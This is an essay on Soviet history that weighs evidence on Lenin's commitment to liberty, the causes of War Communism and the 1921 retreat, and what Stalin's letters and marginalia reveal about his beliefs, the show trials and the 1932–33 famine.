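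*The Bolsheviks in Power* (Alexander Rabinowitch, 2007) puts much less weight on Lenin's personality. It follows the party through its first year of rule in Petrograd. Rabinowitch argues that the party, open and quarrelsome in 1917, changed because it had to survive war, hunger and isolation while its most experienced members left for the army and government offices. He does not think ideology or an existing habit of dictatorship explains the change. The book explains especially well how thousands of ordinary Bolsheviks came to accept dictatorship.

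Lenin's early repression is hard to explain by the civil war, because the newspaper closures, the ban on the Constitutional Democrats and the creation of the Cheka all came before the main fighting. He also knew of an alternative and rejected it. In November 1917 several of his own ministers resigned because he would not share power with the other socialist parties, and they warned that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only by political terror. In his *Letter to Vyacheslav Molotov for Members of the Politbureau* (1922), written after he had won the war, he asked for harsher reprisals against the Mensheviks and told the Politburo to instruct the courts accordingly. Defenders can point out that the regime was still fragile after strikes, peasant risings and the 1921 naval mutiny at Kronstadt, but a government that suspends liberty for every danger will seldom find a safe time to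 restore it.

Lih gives the most sympathetic portrait of Lenin, who he thinks held all his life to one idea, that the workers would lead the Russian people to freedom. In *A hundred years is enough*, Lih (2024) accuses academic historians of an "inverted" Lenin cult, which keeps the Soviet legend that Lenin made the revolution almost alone but turns the hero into a villain. He points out that the April Theses called on the Bolsheviks, as a weak minority in the soviets, to win workers over by patient explanation. Tamás Krausz, a Hungarian Marxist historian, likewise argues in *Reconstructing Lenin* that Lenin never gave up the goal of a self-governing society, even when circumstances drove his policies away from it.

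Lih's evidence is strong for April 1917, when Lenin does seem to have expected the workers to come to agree with him. It is weaker on what he would do if they later changed their minds. After workers voted for Mensheviks in 1918, his party treated the result as a mistake to correct. Lenin could have sincerely trusted the workers and still overruled them if he was certain he knew what they really wanted.

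Naughton makes the boldest recent case that Lenin supported political liberty. He quotes Lenin's 1905 claim that anyone who seeks socialism by a path other than political democracy will reach "absurd and reactionary" conclusions. He also cites the 1903 party programme, which Lenin helped to write and which demanded universal suffrage, a secret ballot and elections every two years. Victor Sebestyen's biography, as Naughton reads it, infers that Lenin cannot have meant such statements because the state he built had no democratic institutions. Naughton rightly objects that Lenin may have broken promises he meant when he made them, but he calls the question of Lenin's sincerity unanswerable.

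A simpler reading of these quotations is that Lenin valued political liberty as a means. Karl Kautsky, whom Lenin then admired, called political liberties the "light and air" of the workers' movement, meaning that socialists needed them to organise. Lenin could have sincerely wanted liberty for this reason under the tsar and seen no further need for it once his party ruled.

Naughton replies that war pushed the Bolsheviks into repression step by step, and that historians forgive Lincoln and Roosevelt for their own wartime measures. But both presidents stood for re-election during their wars, and Lincoln did so even though he expected to lose.

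He also traces the hostile view of Lenin to Menshevik émigrés with old grudges. Julius Martov, the Menshevik leader and once Lenin's close friend, could be dismissed on these grounds, but he was accurate when he protested in 1918 that the Bolsheviks had denounced the death penalty before taking power and were now using it. Luxemburg is much harder to dismiss, because she admired the Bolsheviks' daring and blamed many of their troubles on the failure of German workers to rise. She warned that without free elections, a free press and open debate, the soviets too would become lifeless, until a few dozen party leaders ruled through a bureaucracy, but she did not accuse the Bolsheviks of bad faith. Her essay shows that someone who shared Lenin's goal could see within a year where his methods were leading, though he could not have heeded it in 1918 because it was published only in 1922, after her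 death.

### What Lenin thought had gone wrong

Lenin's own doubts came late and concerned party workers, the state administration and his likely successors. In October 1921 he named the three chief enemies of party workers as communist conceit, illiteracy and bribery. By communist conceit he meant the habit of trying to solve every problem by orders from above. After two strokes in December 1922 he dictated notes and articles from his sickbed. He complained that the Bolsheviks had taken over the tsar's administration and changed it only superficially. In the notes that became known as his testament he found fault with every likely successor, and on 4 January 1923 he proposed removing Stalin as general secretary for being too rude.

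Some historians read these texts as the start of a turn towards a less authoritarian system. Brooks and Chernyavskiy are sceptical and see mostly the confusion and anger of a sick man whom Stalin had cut off from politics. Stephen Kotkin has questioned whether Lenin dictated the passages on Stalin, but most historians accept that he did. Lenin's proposed remedies support the sceptics. He wanted to add 50 or 100 ordinary workers to the party's Central Committee and to merge some of the inspection offices. He did not propose to let other parties return, to free the press or to lift the ban on factions.

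The notes are nevertheless some of the better evidence that he was sincere. He dictated them a few minutes a day, when he could hardly expect to govern again, and in them he admitted that the state he had founded worked badly. A man who cared only about his own power would have had less reason to plan how the country should be run without him. The notes are equally good evidence that he still believed in his party's exclusive right to rule, because he blamed officials' manners, education and numbers, and never the party's monopoly on power. Another stroke in March 1923 left him unable to speak. Party leaders had the testament read to delegates in May 1924, four months after his death, and kept Stalin in his post.

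## War Communism as a leap to communism or an emergency measure

Between the summer of 1918 and the spring of 1921, during the civil war, the Bolsheviks tried to run Russia's economy with as little buying and selling as possible. Historians dispute why they pursued this policy, known as War Communism. If the leaders persisted with it because they thought communism was arriving, they believed in the promise strongly enough to endanger their own power for it. If they only wanted to feed soldiers and workers until they had won the war, we can infer very little about their beliefs from the policy, because cynical leaders would also have needed to feed them.

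### How the system worked

In May 1918 the government claimed all the grain that peasants did not need for food and seed, and sent armed detachments of workers to collect it. Officials could not measure what each household had to spare, so from January 1919 they used a levy, the *razverstka*. Moscow set a quota for each province, and local officials divided it among the villages. The state paid in paper money that bought almost nothing. In *The Tax in Kind*, Lenin (1921) admitted that the state had taken the peasants' whole surplus and sometimes part of what they needed themselves.

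The government nationalised large factories in June 1918. In November 1920 it extended this to workshops with more than five workers if they had an engine, or more than ten if they did not. Central committees allocated materials and took the output, mostly without payment. In the towns, manual workers received the largest food rations and former property owners the smallest. Private trade in food and most other goods was a crime, though townspeople relied heavily on "bagmen" who smuggled food in by train. By January 1921 prices were more than ten thousand times their 1913 level, and the state increasingly gave its employees goods instead of wages. From early 1920 it could assign people to compulsory work, and it kept some army units together to cut timber and repair railways.

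By 1921 large-scale industry produced about a fifth of what it had in 1913. Petrograd lost more than two-thirds of its people between 1917 and 1920, and Moscow about half, as workers returned to their villages for food. In Tambov, a grain province south-east of Moscow, peasants revolted in August 1920 and had tens of thousands of fighters by the winter. The commanders who crushed them took hostages and authorised poison gas. At the Kronstadt naval base, sailors rebelled at the start of March 1921, demanding free elections to the soviets and an end to the grain detachments. About 50,000 people took part in the assault that recaptured the base, and an estimated 10,000 were killed or wounded, according to New Politics' *Beyond Kronstadt*. Then drought struck the Volga region, where the grain levy had left peasants with few reserves. The famine of 1921–1922 and accompanying diseases killed roughly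 five million people, though estimates vary widely.

Scholars also disagree about how much of this collapse the policy caused. Boris Brutzkus, an economist who lived through it, thought the system would have failed even in peacetime. As Paul Craig Roberts recounts in *War Communism* (1970), Brutzkus pointed out that the central committees received the factories' output without any common measure of its value, so they could not tell which factories used coal or steel well and had no rational basis for deciding where to send more. Lars Lih puts more weight on the wars. In *The Bolshevik Sowing Committees of 1920* (1990), he argues that after six years in which the military absorbed industry's output and farmers could not replace their equipment, many peasants were becoming unable to produce a surplus, whatever their incentives. Both may be right, since Brutzkus was explaining why factories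 failed and Lih was explaining why farms did.

### Lenin's two explanations

In *The Tax in Kind*, a pamphlet he finished in April 1921, Lenin called War Communism a "makeshift" that war and ruin had forced on his party. He wrote that the party deserved credit for it because it would have lost the war without the grain. But he thought it could never have been the right policy for a country of small farmers, who should receive manufactured goods in exchange for their crops. To show that he had long thought so, he reprinted pages from the spring of 1918 in which he had recommended "state capitalism", meaning private business under state control, as a step forward for Russia. He admitted that some Communists had tried to ban all private exchange, and he called such a ban foolish and suicidal.

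Six months later he gave a different account. In *Fourth Anniversary of the October Revolution*, Lenin (1921) wrote that the party had presumed, without thinking it through, that the state could simply order production and distribution on communist lines in a country of small farmers, and that experience had proved it wrong. Three days later, in a report to party educators published as *The New Economic Policy And The Tasks Of The Political Education Departments* (1921), he called the grain levy a "direct communist approach" to feeding the towns and the main cause of that spring's crisis. He said the party had suffered a worse defeat on the economic front than any the White armies had inflicted.

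Lenin tried to combine the two accounts at the *Seventh Moscow Gubernia Conference of the Russian Communist Party* (1921) on 29 October. He used the example of the Japanese general Nogi, who lost thousands of men in direct assaults on the Russian fortress of Port Arthur before taking it by siege. Lenin argued that the assaults were necessary because Nogi could not have known the fortress's strength without them, but that his army then had to treat them as a mistake in order to change its methods. Lenin also said that he had reread the party's writings from March and April 1918 and found in them the assumption that Russia could go straight to socialism. In his spring 1921 pamphlet, he had used his own writing from almost the same weeks as proof of his caution.

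Each of Lenin's accounts was useful to him when he gave it. In April he was answering Mensheviks and others who had blamed the party for War Communism, and his best answer was to plead necessity. In October he faced party members who resisted the new policy, and he told them they would not understand it unless they saw the old one as a mistake. The October account was more damaging to him, since he conceded that the party had ignored its own earlier warnings about a long transition, so it deserves somewhat more trust.

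In *October 1921*, his introduction to a new translation of the anniversary article, Lih (2011) doubts that Lenin's admission of error referred to War Communism. He notes that Lenin was vague about when the party had miscalculated, and thinks the criticism best fits Lenin's own economic plans of 1917. That is a fair reading of the article, but it is hard to reconcile with the speech to the educators, in which Lenin dated the error himself. He said that the party's plans in early 1918 had been much more cautious than its actions from the second half of 1918 to 1920.

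A note Lenin wrote on 12 October 1919 is better evidence, because he had no failed policy to excuse at the time. Georgy Chicherin, the commissar for foreign affairs, had described the economy as state capitalism. Lenin disagreed and called the party's struggle against peasants and capitalists who were trying to preserve production for the market "the first stage of a transition to communism". Biggart quotes the note against Lih's view that the policy was a reluctant response to an emergency. A White army was advancing on Moscow that week, so Lenin could easily have described the policy as a war measure, but he didn't. Still, "first stage" does not suggest that he thought communism was close.

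### Emergency, ideology or both

Maurice Dobb, a British Marxist economist, and E. H. Carr, who wrote a long history of the revolution, made the emergency interpretation dominant in the West after the Second World War. Dobb thought that the Bolsheviks had improvised in response to scarcity and war, and he dismissed their grander statements as "flights of leftist fancy". Carr gave ideology a larger role, but he suspected that when Bolsheviks argued for abolishing money or conscripting labour, they were mostly finding theoretical reasons for measures they could not avoid.

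Roberts objected that Dobb relied on what Lenin said afterwards and cited no statement from the time that called War Communism temporary. He also argued that Dobb contradicted himself by insisting that the programme had been necessary while quoting Lenin calling it a mistake. Roberts added that the name "New Economic Policy" implies that the Bolsheviks thought they had had an economic policy before.

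One of Roberts's examples concerns public finance. In May 1919 a congress of finance officials resolved to merge local budgets with the central one, a decision that R. W. Davies, a historian of the Soviet budget, attributed to the emergency. The government took until mid-1920 to carry it out, by which time money budgets hardly mattered. Roberts asks why anyone would wait a year to apply an emergency measure. The example weakens the case that war necessity drove every decision, though a disorganised government might well have taken that long.

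In Roberts's view, the Bolsheviks wanted to replace the market with direct distribution because Marxists thought that commerce estranged people from one another and from their work. He does not claim that they had a blueprint. The war determined how they pursued this aim, and direct distribution turned into confiscation at gunpoint. The Hungarian economist László Szamuely and the American Peter Boettke also stress ideology. Bertrand Patenaude sees utopianism especially in the leaders' hope that peasants would learn to surrender grain out of duty to the state.

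Alec Nove and Silvana Malle, who wrote two of the standard economic histories of the period, think that circumstances and ideas reinforced each other. Shortages led officials to seize goods, and their beliefs made seizure look like progress, so they had less reason to look for another solution. If this is right, we should find that the Bolsheviks met real emergencies with measures other governments had used, but carried them further and kept them longer than the emergencies required.

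### Comparing governments and dates

Marxism is not needed to explain why the Bolsheviks collected grain by quota in wartime, because earlier Russian governments had used some of the same measures. The tsar's ministers assigned grain quotas to the provinces in late 1916, and the Provisional Government declared a state monopoly of grain in March 1917. Both governments also controlled prices and directed war production. The food officials who introduced the Bolshevik levy saw it as a concession to the peasants. The state had previously tried to claim every household's surplus, and the levy demanded a fixed total instead.

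The order of events in 1918 also favours the emergency interpretation. In *War Communism (1918–1921)*, the Trotskyist writer Tony Cliff says that in March and April Lenin planned a long process of reform, and that civil war shattered this plan from May. The state monopoly on advertising shows how gradual the first plans were. The new government introduced it late in 1917, and as Lenin pointed out at the Moscow conference, it made sense only if private newspapers and firms were going to survive.

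But earlier governments had not tried to suppress nearly all private trade or run small workshops. And some of the most radical measures came after the danger had passed. The Bolsheviks had an armistice with Poland in October 1920, and the last major White army fled the Crimea in mid-November. On 29 November the government nationalised the small workshops. In December it began to abolish charges for rations and fuel, and in January 1921 it stopped charging rent for state housing. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this argument about timing most bluntly in *Lenin and the First Communist Revolutions, VII*, where he says that Lenin relabelled the policy as a wartime expedient only after it had proved disastrous.

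Lih replies that the economic emergency outlasted the fighting. Lenin complained in 1920 that there was no bread because there was no coal, and no coal because there was no bread. The state had nothing to give peasants for their grain until factories could supply the villages. Bolsheviks therefore described the levy as a loan that the towns would repay in goods once industry recovered. Lih finds no period when they preferred coercion to exchange in principle.

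He tests this on a law that other historians had treated as the height of War Communism. In December 1920 a congress of soviets set up committees to make peasants sow enough land. The plan relied heavily on compulsion, but its supporters did not present it as a step towards communist farming. Lenin mocked the existing collective farms as almshouses and said that the country had to rely on individual peasants. Official instructions warned propagandists not to describe the law as a way of "communizing the peasantry". The main author of the scheme, Valerian Osinsky, became an ardent supporter of the New Economic Policy a few months later, which suggests that he had not thought in December that communism was arriving.

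Lih's evidence shows that the leaders were not trying to make the villages communist in the winter of 1920–21. It does much less to explain why the state nationalised workshops when it could not supply the factories it already owned. Free rations and housing are easier to explain by circumstances, because money was worthless and collecting it was hardly worth the trouble. Lih grants that all Bolsheviks in 1920 were committed to the grain monopoly, and that no supporter of replacing the levy with a tax publicly called for free trade. An exhausted government may seize grain because it has nothing to offer for it, but that does not explain why it would stop peasants and townspeople from trading with each other.

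The same man could hold both attitudes. Biggart lists the economist Yuri Larin among those who saw War Communism as an early form of communism, but in late 1920 Larin also wrote that collective farms must take second place to ordinary peasant farms.

In *Interview with Lars T. Lih*, Lih calls the supposed Bolshevik "euphoria" of 1920 a myth that historians on the left and right have sustained together. Moshe Lewin, who wanted economic reform in the Soviet Union of his own day, found it convenient to link Soviet practices with the alleged madness of War Communism, and Conquest and Malia gladly cited him. Lih concedes that this does not make Lewin wrong. There was some elation that spring. Earl Ziemke describes Lenin opening the party congress of March 1920 by declaring victory over world capitalism and predicting that Germany would soon have a Soviet government. But Lenin was speaking in public,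 just after a general strike had defeated a right-wing coup in Berlin, and his speech shows hope for revolution abroad, not confidence in Russia's economy.

This evidence best supports Nove and Malle. Hunger and war largely explain the grain levy, while belief does more to explain the hostility to trade and the attempt to take over small workshops. The Bolsheviks probably thought that state distribution was leading them towards communism, but there is little sign that Lenin thought they had almost reached it.

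### The retreat of March 1921

The leaders had considered replacing the levy with a tax well before the revolts of 1921. Trotsky proposed it in February 1920, but the Central Committee rejected the idea. The Politburo took it up again a year later. According to the editorial note to Lenin's *Letter to Nikolay Krestinsky, February 16, 1921*, he wrote the letter at a meeting where members were deciding whether *Pravda*, the party newspaper, should publish an article in favour of a tax. The Kronstadt sailors had not yet risen, so their revolt hastened a change that was already under discussion.

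In his private *Letter to Alexander Tsiurupa, March 8, 1921*, Lenin (1921) told the food commissar that peasants needed free economic exchange and added, "Otherwise, we shall collapse." A week later, in his *Report On The Substitution Of A Tax In Kind*, he introduced the tax in kind to the party congress as "primarily and mainly a political question". The decree of 21 March, the All-Russian Central Executive Committee's *The Tax in Kind* (1921), set the tax below what the levy had taken so that peasants could dispose more freely of what they grew.

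At first Lenin hoped that peasants would barter their surplus produce for factory goods under state supervision. In October he told the Moscow conference that this had failed because people had started buying and selling instead. He said the party would have to retreat further and accept money and trade. The state also leased out small businesses. In the Donets coalfield, peasants who leased small mines were producing well and paying about 30 per cent of their coal as rent.

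Lenin had changed his mind about the means but not about his party's right to rule. The congress that approved the tax also tightened the leaders' control over party members. Whether he still believed in communism is harder to judge from the retreat. He said that the country would never reach communism without trade and personal incentives, but a cynic would have needed the same justification. Both a believer and a cynic would have retreated to save the government, because a believer could not build communism after losing power.

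The decision to continue War Communism until 1921 also does not clearly show that the leaders were willing to risk power for the promise of equality. They knew about the Tambov revolt from the summer of 1920, but in his October 1921 speech Lenin said that the party had "uncalculatingly assumed" a direct transition to communism. If they underestimated the danger, they were not knowingly risking their power. Their persistence is better evidence that they believed their methods would work.

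Some party members hated the retreat, which is stronger evidence that they believed in the goal. Lenin described Communists who asked what could remain of communism if its immediate task was "ordinary, common, vulgar, paltry trade". At the Moscow conference, a delegate named Semkov protested that nobody in prison had taught them to trade. Some may have feared losing their jobs in the offices that ran the old system. But the new policy had probably saved the government that employed them, so members who cared only about their careers would have had more reason for relief than despair.

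## What Stalin's private letters and library show

Lenin's retreat lasted about seven years. In 1928 Stalin had officials seize grain from the peasants again, and late in 1929 he began forcing them into collective farms. Historians can follow his thinking in these years unusually closely through his letters. He spent long summer holidays at his villa on the Black Sea, where he had no reliable telephone line to Moscow, so he wrote to his allies to tell them what he wanted.

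### The letters and the books

Many of the letters went to Vyacheslav Molotov, who became head of the government in December 1930. *Stalin's Letters to Molotov, 1925-1936* (1995) reports that Molotov, long retired and in disgrace, gave the party archive 79 letters and notes from those years in December 1969. In *Peaches from Our Tree*, R. W. Davies counts 77. Archivists kept the letters secret for another twenty years.

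Nobody knows what Molotov held back. He handed over nothing from 1928 or 1934 and very little from after 1930, and the Russian editors suspect that he chose the most "harmless" papers to hand over. He remained loyal to Stalin's memory until he died in 1986, so he had reason to remove any letter in which Stalin mocked communism or ordered a crime. Stalin's letters to Lazar Kaganovich, published in English in 2003, fill part of the gap. Kaganovich managed the Politburo's business during Stalin's absences from 1931.

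Stalin also made notes in the books he read. In *Stalin's Library*, the historian Geoffrey Roberts describes a collection of more than 20,000 volumes, spread among Stalin's homes and offices. Officials broke it up after his death, but archivists kept about 400 of the texts he had marked. Erik van Ree used them to study Stalin's political thought and, according to Davies and Harris, found that the non-fiction was overwhelmingly Marxist and that Stalin kept annotating it until the end of his life.

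### Marxism behind closed doors

Stephen Kotkin thinks the archives show that Stalin held his communist convictions deeply. He told Noden (2016), in *Faculty Book*, that communists, including Stalin, "spoke the same way behind closed doors as they did in public". In *Understanding Stalin*, a review of Kotkin's first volume, Applebaum (2014) agrees that outsiders should take Stalin's wooden language seriously, because he usually did what he said he would do.

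Van Ree also concludes that Stalin was a committed Marxist, if Marxism is defined broadly. He argues that earlier Marxists and other Western revolutionaries had already proposed most of the ideas people credit to Stalin, such as building socialism in a single country. Roberts goes further and calls Stalin a dedicated idealist who valued ideas as much as power. In his account, Stalin blamed disappointing results on the people and never on the cause.

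Davies and Harris explain the reasoning behind Kotkin's claim. If Stalin had used Marxism only to impress the public, he should have dropped it in letters to his friends, but he didn't. However, these friends were also Bolsheviks, and he expected Molotov to show many of the letters to other allies in the Politburo. He still needed their votes in the 1920s, and they could have used a written admission of disbelief to ruin him. He knew that private remarks could be dangerous. In the autumn of 1930 he turned on Sergei Syrtsov, the head of the Russian republic's government, apparently because an informer had reported what Syrtsov was saying to his associates.

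A careful cynic would therefore also have written to Molotov in Marxist terms. Suppose 95 in 100 believers and 80 in 100 cynics would have done so. A historian who began with even odds that Stalin was a believer would then put the probability at about 54 per cent, so the letters would be only weak evidence of sincerity. Fitzpatrick has a related worry, that Stalin was a tricky man who left a personal archive so well crafted that it amounts to a work of art.

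Stalin's marginal notes are better evidence, because he had less reason to perform when writing in his own books. In his copy of Trotsky's *Terrorism and Communism*, a 1920 defence of dictatorship and force, he wrote approving remarks beside the arguments. He evidently agreed about the means with Trotsky, whom he later had murdered. He also disagreed privately with someone he supported in public, the botanist Trofim Lysenko. Where Lysenko had written that every science has a class character, Stalin wrote "Ha-ha-ha" and asked about mathematics. This is an exception to Kotkin's rule, though Stalin was laughing at Lysenko's version of Marxism, not at communism.

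Sceptics can also cite Trotsky, who portrayed Stalin as a provincial cynic who had betrayed the revolution. His portrait influenced Western biographers for decades. Trotsky had worked with Stalin for years, but he also had to explain how such a man had beaten him. The World Socialist Web Site (2015), which Trotsky's followers run, points out that by Kotkin's own account Stalin plagiarised two of his theoretical works, one from a dead comrade and one from a living one. The plagiarism shows that Stalin wanted a reputation as a theorist, but he may also have believed what he copied.

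In his biography, Dmitri Volkogonov describes love of power as Stalin's ruling passion. Robert Tucker, in his foreword to the Molotov letters, thinks Stalin also wanted glory and would sacrifice anything except power to get it. Oleg Khlevniuk's view is harder to rebut. He grants that doctrine often determined what Stalin did, but stresses that Stalin adapted it to the needs of his own dictatorship. If so, the doctrine was never likely to require him to give up power, and he sacrificed little by being loyal to it.

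The letters are more revealing when they show Stalin making mistakes that a cynic would probably have avoided. On 5 December 1929 he told Molotov that collective farms were growing "by leaps and bounds". He admitted that they lacked tractors, but claimed that peasants in some regions could sow as much as 50 per cent more land just by pooling their tools. He was thinking of the lower Volga, where officials in one county had raised the share of collectivised farms from 2.2 per cent in June to at least 30 per cent in October. State inspectors had sent back critical reports, but a commission dismissed their doubts. Lars Lih, who edited the English edition of the letters, suggests that the commission's report persuaded Stalin to go ahead with collectivisation everywhere.

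Stalin seems to have believed that collective farms would produce more, because he boasted of rising harvests in his private letters to Molotov. A ruler who wanted only to control the peasants might have made that claim in public, but he would have had much less reason to make it to Molotov, who would have to deal with the consequences. By March 1930 forced collectivization had caused so much damage that Stalin had to call a temporary halt.

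Stalin's foreign plans also went beyond what a purely practical ruler needed. In October 1929, during a dispute with China over a railway in Manchuria, he suggested sending in brigades of mainly Chinese soldiers to start an uprising. They would set up a revolutionary government, "massacre the landowners" and create soviets. A Russian nationalist would also have wanted the railway, but would not have needed a social revolution to get it. Tucker thinks Stalin saw no difference between spreading communism and enlarging the Soviet state.

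### What the prisoners were to confess

In the autumn of 1930 the political police, then called the OGPU, were holding engineers and economists whom they accused of wrecking the economy for foreign powers. They said that Leonid Ramzin, a heating engineer, led an "Industrial Party" and that the economists Nikolai Kondratiev and Alexander Chayanov led a "Toiling Peasant Party", but the police had invented both parties.

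Ramzin testified that Russian capitalists in exile had planned a foreign invasion for 1930 and then put it off. Stalin responded in his *Letter to V.R. Menzhinsky (after October 2, 1930)* (1930), addressed to the head of the OGPU. He called the postponement "very probable and important" and listed questions for the next interrogations. He asked whether the invaders had waited because Poland or Romania was not ready, and why they might wait until 1932. He wanted another alleged leader of the party to read Ramzin's testimony and then answer the same questions. He also wanted Kondratiev and Chayanov, who were denying any wish for an invasion, put "through the wringer".

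These instructions look like a script for a frame-up, and they made any later agreement between the prisoners worthless. But Stalin offered several possible reasons for the delay and asked which was right, whereas a man who knew he was inventing the plot would more likely have chosen one. He added that publishing the testimony abroad would hold off an invasion for a year or two, which makes sense only if he thought someone was planning one. Lih sees another sign of belief in Stalin's admission that the police had not found the "direct line" he was convinced ran from the wreckers to Nikolai Bukharin, his defeated opponent. If Stalin had simply been dictating confessions, he could quickly have obtained one that established the link.

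Lih concludes that Stalin believed in the plot, though he admits this is very hard to believe. Someone who did not believe in the plot might also have written much of the letter, since the police would work harder if they thought the danger was real, and a prudent man would avoid putting an order for a fabrication in writing. The list of unanswered questions still makes it more likely that Stalin believed in the plot.

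He was far less concerned about whether particular people were guilty. In *Letter to V.M. Molotov (not earlier than August 6, 1930)* (1930), he complained that a campaign against a shortage of small change had recovered only 280,000 roubles. He wanted "two or three dozen wreckers" in the finance offices shot, including ordinary cashiers, and he set this number before anyone had shown who was responsible. He also told Molotov it would not be bad if the accused economists disgraced themselves and praised collectivisation in court. In *Stephen Kotkin — How Stalin became the most powerful dictator in history*, an interview with Patel, Kotkin says Bolsheviks in general reasoned that the need to catch hidden enemies justified arresting innocent people too. Stalin may have reasoned the same way in 1937.

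By early December, Inprecor (1930), the news bulletin of the Communist International, was printing Ramzin's confession for readers abroad, which gave Stalin the publicity he wanted. *Nikolai Kondratieff*, a study of Kondratiev's case, reports that he later wrote to the country's leaders to withdraw his testimony and explain how his interrogators had obtained it. Stalin could therefore have learned that the plot was false if he had wanted to.

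### Sacred property

By July 1932 hungry peasants were taking grain from the collective farms' fields. On 20 July Stalin wrote to Kaganovich and Molotov that the courts treated people who stole from the farms and railways as ordinary thieves, who were soon free again. He proposed that the penalty should usually be death, and otherwise at least ten years in prison.

A few days later Stalin suggested how to answer objections. He wrote that capitalism could not have defeated feudalism without making private property sacred and punishing anyone who violated it, and that socialism had to do the same for public property to defeat the selfish habits it had inherited. The decree of 7 August, reproduced in *Ukrainian genocide*, declares public property "sacred and inviolable" and accuses "kulak elements" of threatening loyal farmers.

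A cynic who needed grain would also have asked for the death penalty, but he could have justified it by saying that the towns would go hungry, without mentioning the fall of feudalism. Stalin was, however, preparing Kaganovich to answer other Politburo members, and a cynic would give Marxists a Marxist argument. Still, the comparison was unusual and party orthodoxy did not require it, so Stalin had probably thought about the matter in these terms himself. The letter is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. It also shows that he had come to see the state's grain as the foundation of the new socialist society and the people eating it as a threat.

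### The fear of losing Ukraine

On 11 August 1932 Stalin wrote to Kaganovich that "we may lose Ukraine" if they did not take control of the republic. He had heard that about fifty district party committees in two Ukrainian regions had called the grain plan unrealistic. He thought the Ukrainian party was full of nationalists and agents of Józef Piłsudski, the ruler of Poland. He wanted to replace the party's leaders and turn the republic into a fortress.

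The letter is almost no evidence of whether Stalin believed in communism, because any ruler would fear losing a rich farming region on a hostile border, whether or not he expected a classless society. It is much better evidence of what Stalin knew about the harvest. Fifty committees had told their superiors the truth, and when the news reached Stalin, he took it as a sign of treason.

### What Stalin knew about the famine

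Between 5.5 and 7 million people died in the Soviet famine, most of them in 1932 and 1933. Most recent estimates for Ukraine are between 3.5 and 4 million deaths. Kazakhstan lost well over a million people, a larger share of its population than Ukraine did. Peasants in the North Caucasus and along the Volga also starved.

The state had been taking too much grain for years. In August 1930 Stalin insisted on exporting more of it, although world prices were low, because he needed foreign currency for machinery. Exports rose from 200,000 tonnes in 1929 to 4.8 million in 1930. R. W. Davies, in research summarised by Davies and Harris, finds that Stalin completely failed to foresee the effects of the heavy grain collections of 1931 and 1932.

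Stalin knew about the hunger by the summer of 1932. In the *Letter to L.M. Kaganovich and V.M. Molotov, June 18, 1932* (1932), he recalled that the leadership had refused to let local officials pass the reduced grain plan down to the villages. He acknowledged that parts of Ukraine were in ruin and famine, and blamed officials for dividing the quotas mechanically. He also complained that tens of thousands of Ukrainian farmers were travelling around the country and demoralising other collective farms with their whining.

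Stalin's response was inconsistent. In August 1932 he cut Ukraine's grain quota by about 650,000 tonnes, and he allowed further cuts in the autumn. Grain exports continued that year, though they fell to less than 2 million tonnes. In November the authorities began cutting off manufactured goods to villages that had missed their quotas, while activists searched houses for hidden food. Stalin wanted special punishment for Communists who showed mercy to "saboteurs", according to *Famine in Ukraine*, an introduction to archival documents. On 22 January 1933 he and Molotov ordered the police to stop peasants leaving Ukraine and the Kuban, a largely Ukrainian-speaking district of the North Caucasus. Soviet officials denied the famine and refused foreign help. Yet between February and July 1933 the Politburo and the government released about 320,000 tonnes of grain as food aid, much of it for people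 who would work in the fields.

Robert Conquest's *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986) presented the famine as an attack on the Ukrainian nation as well as on the peasantry. Applebaum calls it "orchestrated starvation" in her review of Kotkin, and argues in *Red Famine* (2017) that Stalin deliberately turned a general food crisis against Ukraine in the autumn of 1932. Andrea Graziosi, who edited the reports of Italian diplomats in Ukraine as *Lettres de Kharkov* (2025), similarly thinks that Stalin did not intend the hunger that began across the Soviet Union in 1931, but later used it as a weapon in Ukraine.

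R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft disagree. In *The Years of Hunger* (2004), they describe leaders struggling with a disaster that they had partly caused but had neither expected nor wanted. They call Stalin's policies brutal, but they found no evidence of a plan to starve Ukrainians. Conquest's view turned out to be fairly close to theirs on this point. In a clarification that they printed, he said he did not think Stalin had inflicted the famine on purpose, only that Stalin could have prevented it and had put other Soviet interests before feeding the starving.

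They still disagree about what happened after November 1932. The strongest evidence of intent is the January order, because a government that wanted only grain had no need to stop starving people from looking for food elsewhere. In December, Stalin had also attacked Ukrainian-language schooling and publishing in the North Caucasus, which had little to do with grain. The evidence against intent is that he gave Ukraine smaller quotas and some food, and treated hungry Kazakhs and Russians with much the same indifference. According to the January order, enemies had organised the flight to discredit collective farms. Stalin had made a similar complaint the previous June, so he may have believed this.

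The letters alone are unlikely to settle the matter. Vasyl Marochko, a Ukrainian historian, says Stalin's correspondence with Kaganovich shows how the two men created the famine. Viktor Kondrashin (2018), a Russian historian writing about the Ukrainian party leader Stanislav Kosior, calls the famine a common tragedy of the Soviet peoples and refers readers to the same volume of letters.

Stalin explained the shortfall in a speech to party leaders in January 1933. He said peasants were holding back grain because they could sell it for more on the market, and he called this "the simplest and most natural logic" (Stalin, 1933). He blamed rural Communists for not collecting the grain faster, and he did not tell his audience that the peasants were starving.

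That spring, the novelist Mikhail Sholokhov wrote privately to Stalin that officials in his home district on the Don were beating and torturing peasants to find grain, and that people there were dying. Stalin sent grain and an investigator. On 6 May he also wrote back that the district's farmers had been waging a "quiet" war against the Soviet state and had been ready to leave the workers and the army without bread. A cynic could have just sent the grain and thanked Sholokhov. That Stalin also argued with him suggests that he believed the peasants were to blame, even after an admirer had told him in detail what was happening to them. He knew that people were starving but was wrong about the cause, and this error allowed him to go on taking their grain.

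### Equality postponed

Stalin wrote little in these letters about the society his policies were supposed to produce, so historians have to rely mainly on his public statements.

In June 1931 Stalin told industrial managers to stop paying skilled and unskilled workers nearly the same wages. Workers were changing jobs constantly, and he thought they would stay and acquire skills if skilled work paid better. He said it was intolerable for a man in a steel-rolling mill to earn no more than a sweeper. He correctly cited Marx and Lenin in support, so the speech did not break the promise of future equality. But it doesn't show that he meant to keep the promise, because any employer with a labour shortage might have raised skilled wages.

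Stalin defended the policy more aggressively in January 1934, in the congress report reprinted in *Problems of Leninism*. Some party members had set up rural communes in which everyone lived alike. He called this levelling a petty-bourgeois absurdity, fit for a sect of ascetics. He said Marxists understood equality as the abolition of classes, with everyone equally free from exploitation and equally obliged to work. This was orthodox but also very convenient for a government that had just cut most people's living standards. A leader who cared only about popularity would probably have mocked equal incomes less.

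In 1939 Stalin moved further from Lenin's version of the goal, telling another congress that the state would survive even under communism if capitalist countries still surrounded it.

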